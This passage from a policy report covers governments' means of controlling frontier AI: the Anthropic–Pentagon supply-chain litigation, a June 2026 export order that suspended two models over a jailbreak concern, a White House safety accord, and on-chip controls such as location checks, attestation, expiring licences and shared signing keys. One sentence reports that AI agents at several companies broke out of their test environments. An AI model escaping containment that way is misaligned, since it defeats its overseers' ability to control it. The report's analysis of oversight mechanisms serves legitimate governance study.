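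Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company, but ruled against the wider punishment of a ban across the government and a boycott by defence contractors. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, thought she had given too little weight to the Pentagon's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that judges may review national security claims, but objected that commanders cannot be sure what they can rely on if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

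The appeals court found that kind of uncertainty sufficient under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic, by its own account, trains Claude not to perform tasks the company wants to prevent, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear later versions would refuse work it considered both necessary and allowed by contract. The majority held that what counts under this law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

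The two rulings are legally compatible because the laws define the risk differently, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the courts disagreed on the facts. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's criticism. The appeals majority found that the designation followed from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also excused as harmless the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before it acted.

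On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover any government contractor, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but a rehearing is more plausible because the panel's judges disagreed.

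### A delivered copy of a model

The lawsuits also produced unusually good evidence about who controls a model after its developer delivers it. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with a sworn statement from its head of public sector work, which the government did not rebut.

Once Anthropic has supplied a model to the Pentagon, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. The model does not change by itself, and nobody can update it in parts like an ordinary program. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before using. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. By the summer the government had dropped its claim about remote interference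 and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

So the Pentagon already had most of the elements of effective control over its own copy. It could see what the copy did, stop it, and give it any task, though the model might refuse some tasks because of its training. But the Pentagon did not control the next version. A government that stops receiving new models can keep using its existing copy but falls behind, much like a breakaway holder that stops receiving new chips.

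This may explain why the ban did not last long in practice. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and briefed senior officials on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it soon afterwards, less than two months after Trump had written that the government would not do business with Anthropic again.

### The export control directive of 12 June

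Anthropic later released two more capable models. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and was available only to a restricted group of customers. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, wherever they were.

Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had disabled both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the case as the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that might have let users obtain help with cybersecurity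 tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's view.

An order about foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the models because an AI company has no practical way to tell the two groups apart. The company knows which account sent a request but rarely knows the user's citizenship. Many requests come from software, such as a sales system or coding tool, that passes on whatever its users type. If fifty programmers share one company's connection and two of them are foreign nationals, all their requests appear to come from a single customer. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Checking everyone's nationality would have taken far longer than switching the models off, and any mistake could have broken the law.

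Greenberg Traurig describes the legal basis only as export control authority. The main export control statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Officials normally apply this rule to technology such as blueprints and source code.

Using a hosted model may not count as an export at all. A customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model weights stay where they are. The Commerce Department had said in guidance going back to 2009 that providing remote computing power was a service and did not itself export the software involved. The government could reply that the answers themselves may contain controlled technology, especially if they explain how to break into a computer system. A court might have accepted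 either argument, but eighteen days left little time to get a ruling. Anthropic had used the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies against the Pentagon, but Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from that law, though constitutional claims remain possible.

In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to bring the model into "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, to assign research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models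 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the models had returned to their mid-June status.

Besides the pause, the government gained testing before release, which gives officials an earlier view of what a company has built than they had before. They can also reimpose the controls. Bove says Anthropic's reasons for staying on good terms with the government include the risk that officials might turn its models off again and its plan to sell shares to the public.

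### What the June order did and did not test

The Commerce Department stopped two leading models about as quickly as Anthropic could read the directive and act on it. Customers used the models through services that Anthropic could switch off, so the department did not need passwords, inspectors or special chips. When a developer hosts its model and is willing to obey, a government has as much control over the model as the developer does.

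Anthropic's willingness to obey may have been the decisive condition. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He also refused the Pentagon, but the contracts he risked there were a limited part of the company's business. Violating export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and twenty years in prison for each offence. Obeying cost Anthropic a few weeks' revenue from two models, and customers could still buy its others.

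If a company had refused, officials could have prosecuted its executives, but the models would have kept running in the meantime. Officials could also have had the power cut at its data centres, but this would have harmed the other tenants. They would still have had to deal with any copies in foreign data centres. None of this happened in June, so the episode does not show how long it would take to stop the models if a company refused.

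The order left the weights in Anthropic's hands and only restricted who could use them. It showed that the government could stop a hosted model but gave the government no means of using that model for its own purposes. It also did not test what happens when someone else holds a stolen copy of the weights. Even lawful hosting by other companies adds a complication, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether any cloud provider was still passing their requests to the suspended models.

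### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After agents at several companies broke out of their test environments over the summer, the government tried a gentler approach. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

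Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed on dates. By the end of 2026 each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for these controls in place. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies only "will aim" to have independent committees of their boards review their compliance by that date.

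The accord's signatories include the five leading AI developers and the main chip designer, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five biggest owners of compute. Developers rent machines from these three companies, so the government would need the companies' help if a developer stopped cooperating. They have made no equivalent promise to provide it.

Each signatory will also choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid criticizing it. The company can also refuse to publish the auditor's findings. Financial auditors face the same conflict, but securities law punishes them for approving false accounts, while the accord has no legal force. The accord may still help a little by making broken promises visible. Because six companies signed at the same time, none has to worry about being the only one to slow down.

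On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, and public interest and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. His appointment may give the force better information about foreign threats, but it also gives a powerful role in civilian industry to an official whose agencies want to use AI themselves.

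The Justice Department has set up its own task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's body. It has asked other prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or settle a case. This could prevent contradictory orders to companies, but as a result a small group close to the president will also hear about most such cases early, and could press for leniency towards firms that cooperate or severity towards those that do not.

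An agreement is less voluntary when the other party can issue a directive like the one in June. Michael threatened to use export controls again in October. Such a threat takes a government very little effort, and after June every developer knows what might follow. A centre that has visibly punished one company can often get the others to agree without punishing them too, by the reasoning of the five-holder example earlier in this report.

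### Buying a stake, or the whole company

A government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, the chipmaker, mostly in exchange for subsidies it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In June 2025 it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. That share cost almost nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

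A golden share would be more useful than an ordinary shareholding for controlling an AI company. Ten per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $97 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and would not have let the government decide anything by itself. A government that owned many shares would also lose money whenever it ordered a dangerous product off the market, and might therefore hesitate to act. A golden share could let the government veto the sale of model weights or the location of data centres, but the veto would apply only to what the board decides openly, and would not reveal whether engineers had obeyed it.

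Some people expect the state to go further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would be running a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a joint venture between the government, the developers and the cloud companies, somewhat like the Pentagon's relationship with its big contractors, rather than confiscation of the laboratories. Government pressure in 2026 moved partway toward this, with testing before release and regular meetings at the White House, but the companies still competed with one another and belonged to their shareholders.

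Full nationalisation would almost certainly need a new act of Congress. It would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Anthropic alone would have cost roughly as much as a year of American military spending. In an emergency, the government could instead rent entire data centres, as President Wilson did with the railroads. It would be harder to decide how much to pay developers for a copy of their model weights.

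### Emergency powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the law closest to Wilson's wartime powers. If the president proclaims a war or the threat of one, he may close any facility for wire communication or let a government department use it, in return for compensation. He may do the same with radio facilities in a broader range of emergencies. A president could try to apply the wire provision to the cables that connect a data centre to the internet. Closing them would cut customers off from a hosted model, and its agents off from the outside systems they work on. It would not stop a training run inside the building, and it is doubtful that a data centre is itself a communications facility. Section 706 also lets the government operate what it takes over, so a president who stretched it to cover data centres could claim the right to run agents there as well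 as to stop them.

### China's levers

The Chinese government needs fewer legal arguments of this kind. Its 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property. Developers must register chatbots and similar services with a regulator before offering them to the public. State bodies also own 1% stakes in units of companies such as ByteDance, which give them a say in how those units are run. The most interesting means of controlling compute is the industry ministry's 2025 plan to link computing centres owned by many operators. It called for common standards and an identifier for each pool of compute by 2026, and a standardised national network of public compute by 2028. If the network only lists spare capacity, it will mainly help the state see what exists, but if it also assigns jobs, it will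 give one authority a routine way to direct machines it does not own, which no American official has. However, the network might not include the private clusters that companies keep for their own models, which matter most for advanced AI.

### The case for such powers, and the case against

Thayer and the appeals judges make a serious point about democracy. American voters choose a president and Congress decides what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can forbid a lawful use of something the army relies on, it takes over a decision that belongs to public officials, even if its motives are good.

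Anthropic's defenders can answer that it claimed only to decide what it would sell, not what the army does. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. This answer is convincing as long as those suppliers are about as good, but it would weaken if one company pulled far ahead, because that company's refusal would then restrict the army almost as much as a law would. The government quickly returned to Anthropic for Mythos, which suggests that its competitors were not perfect substitutes even in the spring of 2026.

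The "all lawful uses" standard also protects people only as well as the law does, and legislators wrote the rules on surveillance when reading millions of people's records took millions of hours of work. An agent fleet removes the need for that labor without breaking the rules. The two restrictions that Anthropic kept cover the tasks that a leader trying to seize power would want to give to machines. A supplier's contract is a poor safeguard against such uses, since Anthropic could not enforce its terms once it had delivered the model, but Congress had not provided a better one.

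The best argument for the power the Commerce Department used is speed. If a model can help its users break into hospitals or power stations, a government cannot wait months for a court. The jailbreak may have been as narrow as Anthropic said, but officials had to decide before they could be sure. Wrongly doing nothing could have been much worse than a mistaken eighteen-day pause, which does limited damage, mostly to customers and the company's income.

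The same speed also makes the power attractive to officials with bad motives. In March, the official who wrote the risk assessment was the one whose negotiations had just failed, and in June Anthropic had received no detailed written justification. An administration that wanted to hurt a critic could call almost any model dangerous, because nearly all of them have jailbreaks. Companies that see a competitor punished for arguing in public may also stop reporting problems to officials, which would make it harder for a centre to know which models to stop.

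For these reasons, an order to stop is preferable to an order to serve the government. Hegseth's proposed use of the DPA would have made a capable model work for the government over its maker's objections, and a court could not have undone what the model did before the court ruled. A stop order gives the government no new workforce, and a judge can reverse it. Congress could keep most of the benefit of stop orders by letting officials issue them immediately but requiring written reasons within a few days and a judge's approval within a few weeks for an order to continue. The June directive would have fitted within these limits. Hegseth's boycott would probably have failed the first requirement, since the government's only written case for it was a memorandum that Michael finished three days later.

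## Controls built into chips

The June 2026 order stopped Anthropic's models only because the company's staff switched them off. Functions built into the accelerators, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, could enforce such an order without the company's help and show officials what the machines were doing. Some mechanisms that report on chips already run in data centres, but those that would limit a chip against its owner's wishes exist only as designs.

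### Checking where a chip is

American lawmakers became interested in chip location because of smuggling. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says a shell company or distributor usually imports accelerators legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them to China, in lots ranging from a handful to 10,000.

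A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker installed at the factory, then sends back the signed number. The owner can't prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time, and the signature shows which chip replied. The server measures how long the exchange took.

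Suppose the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. The signal travelled out and back, so it averaged at most 4 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space, so the chip is at most 1,200 km away. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit is about 800 km if the whole route was fibre. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since a radio link is faster than fibre. The chip is probably closer than either limit, because cables bend and network equipment takes time to pass a message on.

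A reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 8 milliseconds rules out mainland China and the southern island of Hainan, which is nearly 1,900 km away. The same delay to a landmark in Hanoi does little to rule out China, because the Chinese border is only about 150 km away. The reply to Hanoi would have to arrive within about one millisecond to do so.

A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, since anyone can delay a reply. A reply after 60 milliseconds could come from a chip 9,000 km away or from one next door on a congested network. The check is therefore useful when an owner wants to prove that a chip is where it should be. If the owner has something to hide, the centre learns only that the chip failed to answer in time, and it has to send an inspector to find out why.

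Researchers have demonstrated the location check on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of what engineers can and can't yet build, cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check locates the key that signed the reply, so it is reliable only if the chip keeps that key secure. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a company in Beijing could rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check.

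### Attestation

Attestation lets a verifier check what a chip is and what software it has loaded. When a recent Nvidia accelerator starts, it accepts only firmware (the basic software that operates the chip) that Nvidia has signed. It then computes short codes from its firmware and settings and signs them with its secret key. A verification service compares the codes with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns pass or fail.

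Nvidia's free monitoring software for data centres, Fleet Intelligence, offers this check daily or on demand. It supports the check on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100. Other services cover the H100. Ansari wrote that attestation did not yet work for jobs spread over several accelerators, but Intel's documentation for its own service now lists support for single and multiple H100s and B200s. This still falls far short of attesting a frontier training run, which uses thousands of accelerators at once.

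Existing checks confirm only that a program was unaltered when the accelerator loaded it, according to *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers had shown that an attacker could exploit a flaw in a running program to redirect it to different instructions, which a check at loading cannot detect. WarpGuard records the path a program takes through its code, on both the main processor and the accelerator, and compares it with a map of permitted paths. An accelerator runs thousands of threads, but groups of 32 normally execute the same instructions together, so one record per group is enough.

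The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices, but not on data-centre chips. It detected the redirected program and moderately slowed standard benchmarks and eight AI workloads. WarpGuard also assumes that the operating system and drivers are trustworthy. Because a data centre's owner controls both, WarpGuard could help the owner detect an intruder but wouldn't help a central authority detect misuse by the owner.

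Even perfect attestation would reveal little about what the chips are used for. An operator could use the same model and serving software to sort insurance claims or to search citizens' messages, and the signed statement would be identical in either case.

### Metering

A meter counts how many calculations a chip performs. H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but engineers added them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner, though possibly good enough where cloud companies cooperate. A sealed meter that the owner could not alter would be more reliable, but Ansari's survey found no working prototype.

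A centre can learn very little from one chip's meter. An accelerator about as fast as an H100, kept 40% busy for 30 days, performs roughly 10²¹ operations. Ten thousand of them perform 10²⁵, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Each meter records only that its chip was busy, as it would if the chip were serving advertisements. To detect a training run, the centre has to add up thousands of readings and establish that they belong to the same job. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have appeared as 58 separate jobs, each far below a reporting threshold.

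Software that recognises training from power use, network traffic and similar signals has had better results. In one test it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But if only 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training, and the software were right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. About five in six alarms would then be false. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work.

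Most of these methods are meant for training, and Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing the use of finished models. A centre could use a meter to ration an agent fleet's computing power. Halving a holder's permitted operations would roughly halve the number of agents the holder could run, but the centre would not know whether the remaining agents were writing software or attacking a power company.

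### Licences that expire

A chip could also refuse to work without current permission. The most detailed design, by the engineer James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each in control of some circuit the chip needs. As Ansari describes it, a licence works like this:

1. A block generates a random number.
2. The licensing authority signs a licence that contains the number and an allowance of computation.
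3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the chip.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works.
5. When it reaches zero, the block halts its circuit and the chip stops producing correct results.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for protection against an attacker who deduces the key from tiny changes in power use or disturbs the voltage during a check. Makers of payment cards have found such protection costly.

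The main advantage of a licence over an "off" command is that the holder cannot defeat it by disconnecting the chip. A disconnected chip doesn't receive the command, but it also can't renew its licence, so it stops when the licence expires.

But a chip may stop too late. If licences last 30 days and come up for renewal on different dates, a government that stops renewing them has to wait 15 days on average for a chip to halt, and up to 30 for the last one. Daily licences would shorten the delay, and a million chips would need only about 12 signatures a second. But if a fault then stopped the licensing authority from issuing licences for more than a day, every chip it licensed would halt, including those used by hospitals and banks.

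A related proposal from the research organisation RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. It resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial service that lets customers pay to unlock features of their processors. The service shows that makers can lock and unlock features after a sale, but not that a lock would hold if an owner whose whole business was at stake tried to break it. Even at 1% of its normal performance, Colossus 2 would have the power of almost 15,000 H100s, enough for a sizeable agent fleet.

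### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie has also worked on a more ambitious device that could do all of these things. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. Nobody could trigger that circuit remotely.

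The guarantee processor would follow rules that could change after the sale. To keep them current, it could require new firmware regularly, such as every three months, and block the accelerator if the owner did not install it. Depending on the arrangement, the owner, a government or a group of states could write the rules. One rule might require a licence for any training run above a certain size. Another might require regular tests of a model's abilities during training and halt the run if the scores were too high.

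Encrypting the weights would be the most useful function for controlling copied models. A guarantee processor could encrypt the weights it releases so that only particular other devices could decrypt them, and a thief who copied the file could not run it. This would have made the third firm's copy useless in the opening example of the government and the three firms. The protection works only if the developer trained the model on such devices or moved it there before anyone copied it.

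The processor could also combine measurements from many chips into one statement, such as that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing anything else about the model. This would help rival states check compliance with a treaty without learning each other's methods.

All this is still a design. Petrie and his colleagues say they are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and to support simpler rules. They also concede that a model could be trained to do badly in the required tests, and they have no good solution yet. Nobody has published how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor. A processor can check a rule such as "no more than 10²⁵ operations", but some rules may be impossible to write, such as "no help with an unlawful seizure of power", which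 depends on facts outside the data centre.

### How ready these mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and limiting AI compute on a four-point scale of technical readiness. Some have more than one rating because an easy version is more developed than a secure one.

| Rating | What it means | Mechanisms in or on the chip | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | None | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
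| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software; attestation with existing commercial chips | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | Sealed meters, expiring licences, off switches, flexible guarantees, attestation that resists a hostile state | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
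| Speculative | A concept only | Approval of training runs by several parties; limits on connections between chips | |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Ansari relays an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough chips would have them about 4 years after that. If companies began in January 2027, they would finish development between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may have factories for advanced chips, and it would be harder to make every manufacturer build in the controls.

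These ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, not from tests. Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence for general use in May 2026, a month after Ansari's survey, so software location checks arguably now belong in the top row, at least where the owner cooperates.

It is harder to judge how well a mechanism would resist an uncooperative owner. Intel SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, is a discouraging example because researchers repeatedly broke into it after it went on sale. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another and were never meant to resist someone with physical access to the chip and a laboratory.

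Ansari distinguishes between attacks by companies that want to save money, by well-funded groups outside governments, and by states. Even a state would struggle to open chips one by one. If a laboratory needed 100 hours for each, 10,000 chips would take a million hours, or about 500 working years. But a software flaw in the licence check, or a weakness hidden in the design before manufacture, could affect every chip at once. Ansari therefore does not expect any chip to be tamper-proof, and thinks the mechanisms should make cheating expensive and leave traces that inspectors can find.

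The large cloud companies are hard to place in this scheme. They are commercial, but they employ excellent engineers, and a company about to lose all its data centres to a shutdown would have a much stronger motive to bypass the controls than a firm trying to avoid a fee.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and lawmakers have since changed its requirements. A draft amendment on the House Rules Committee's website (2025) would have made the government require, within a year, a mechanism "that permits location verification" on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a milder version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let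 some of their existing security practices count toward compliance.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment. The demonstrations on H100s and Nvidia's own product make Foster's account believable.

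On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A company might therefore comply by counting its chips regularly, without adding any new function to the hardware.

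In the same week, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. In 2025 Nvidia had presented the software as optional and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Fleet Intelligence already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia would continue to check chips at customers' sites. The software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. It can only read data, so it cannot stop a chip from running.

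A hundred thousand is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not announced a starting date. Nvidia has also not announced penalties for a customer that refuses. It could presumably stop selling to such a customer, which would hurt a growing company more than one that already has the chips it wants.

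Both the act and Nvidia's rule are meant to keep chips out of China. Neither would let the American government see what Google, Oracle or SpaceXAI does with chips inside the United States, where most of the largest sites are. Neither would directly help the government stop an American agent fleet, though Congress could later build further controls on the landmark servers and signing keys.

### Who holds the keys

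Anyone who can sign licences can stop machines by refusing to sign. This power would help a usurper as much as a lawful government, as would the direct shutdown in the five-holder example.

With a single government key, officials could act fast and without anyone else's agreement. A faction that captured the key could let the licences of a newspaper's cloud provider, or those of the courts, expire. Although the key can only stop machines, it could also help someone seize power by using them, if one holder cooperated and the faction disabled all the others. For example, Google has a quarter of the world's AI compute. If it alone kept its licences, that quarter would be nearly all that still worked, and a leader with Google's support would face no comparable agents.

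If the chipmaker holds the key, the government needs the company's cooperation to use it. The company's lawyers can demand a court order and its engineers can refuse, as Anthropic did in February. But the maker's home government can put pressure on it, and a thief or a disloyal employee could get the key from a single organisation. The maker might also use the key for commercial advantage, for example against a customer that bought from a competitor. Nvidia already has some of this power, since its accelerators run only firmware it has signed, although an owner can decline to install an update. A maker's key would not restrain companies that design their own chips, since Google would hold the keys to its TPUs and Amazon the keys to Trainium.

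Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share control of licences and rules, like the nine countries that share a kill switch in an earlier example. The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose there are five parties, and each independently has a 5% chance in a given year of falling under the control of someone who wants to abuse the system.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Chance that captured parties could shut chips down | Chance that they could license a forbidden run |
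|---|---|---|
| One, from a single authority | 5% | 5% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Five of five | 23% | Almost zero |

If every party must sign, any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing. Requiring three of five signatures protects about equally against both kinds of abuse, but a government facing a runaway fleet then has to persuade two others to withhold their signatures, perhaps at night and on evidence it would rather not share. The low percentages depend on the parties being independent. If one powerful state could put pressure on three of the five, the arrangement would be hardly better than a single key.

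This shared control is the least developed part of the scheme. Ansari rates it speculative because nobody has built a prototype, decided who would sign, or settled what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

A key that can change rules is more dangerous than one that only renews licences. If the rules decide which devices may decrypt a model, somebody who captured the key for changing them could add his own devices and run the model himself. It would make sense to use separate keys and to require more signatures to change rules than to renew licences. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules. A hospital could then keep running its existing systems whatever the key-holders decided later, but the key-holders would also be unable to stop a dangerous system that somebody had wrongly put on the list.

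### An off switch in other countries

Most countries import their AI accelerators, so a remote off switch controlled by the United States would give it the power to shut down computers in their hospitals, banks and armies. An ally might reasonably ask whether its machines would keep running during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this concern the main obstacle to remote shutdown, ahead of any engineering problem, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot switch off a country's reactors.

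Nvidia's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would also help attackers, because it would create a single point of failure. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s. The government kept copies of the chip's keys, researchers found serious flaws in it, and customers did not want a product that let officials listen in. Nvidia has commercial reasons to oppose anything that makes foreign buyers nervous, but the security argument is sound. Even a small chance that a hostile intelligence service could halt a country's accelerators during a war would be a serious drawback.

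Supporters can answer that the Clipper Chip let officials read private messages, whereas a licence check need not read anything. They can publish the design so that foreign engineers can inspect it, and include the importing countries among the signatories. They can also leave out the shutdown switch and check only location. A government could then still catch smugglers and threaten to cut off their future supplies, while whoever captured the system could at worst find out where chips are.

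Allies might accept shared control, since it would replace their current dependence on American supplies with a vote. China is less likely to accept it, because it is trying hard to make its own accelerators and would have another reason to avoid imported ones. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study in which overly strict export controls speed up the development of a rival's chip industry. A switch that the rival could never fully inspect would probably have a similar effect. A treaty might overcome this if Chinese engineers could inspect the factories and China held enough signatures to block a shutdown, but China could then block even a shutdown that everyone else wanted.

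### Chips already installed

Controls built into chips would do little about the accelerators now in use. A security block is part of the circuit, so nobody can add one to a finished chip. If a chip already has a protected key, its owner can install new software that checks location or reports on use, but can usually remove it too. The August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would have applied when chips left the country or changed hands abroad, so it would not have covered an accelerator that stayed where it was installed.

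Chips without licences would soon make up a small share of the world's compute if the industry kept growing quickly. Suppose that all new chips had licences from the start of 2029 and that the world's compute tripled every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration. Chips sold before then would provide a third of the total after one year and just over 1% after four. If compute only doubled each year, they would provide about 6% after four years.

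But the absolute amount of unlicensed computing power would be huge. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Before the first licensed chip was sold, three years of growth would bring that to 540 million if the stock tripled each year, or 160 million if it doubled. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the size of Colossus 2. A holder with a small part of this stock could run a copied model with a large agent fleet until the chips wore out. To stop it, the centre would have to find the building and cut the power.

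## Inspecting data centres and finding hidden ones

A central authority that can't rely on controls inside the chips can still count the chips, measure the power they draw and question the people who run them. Two reports describe how. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how governments such as those of the US and China could check on each other, and concluded that inspectors with access to data centres can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and worked out six largely separate ways to catch a violator. One uses features built into chips, and the other five use attached devices or people.

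### Declarations and how to check them

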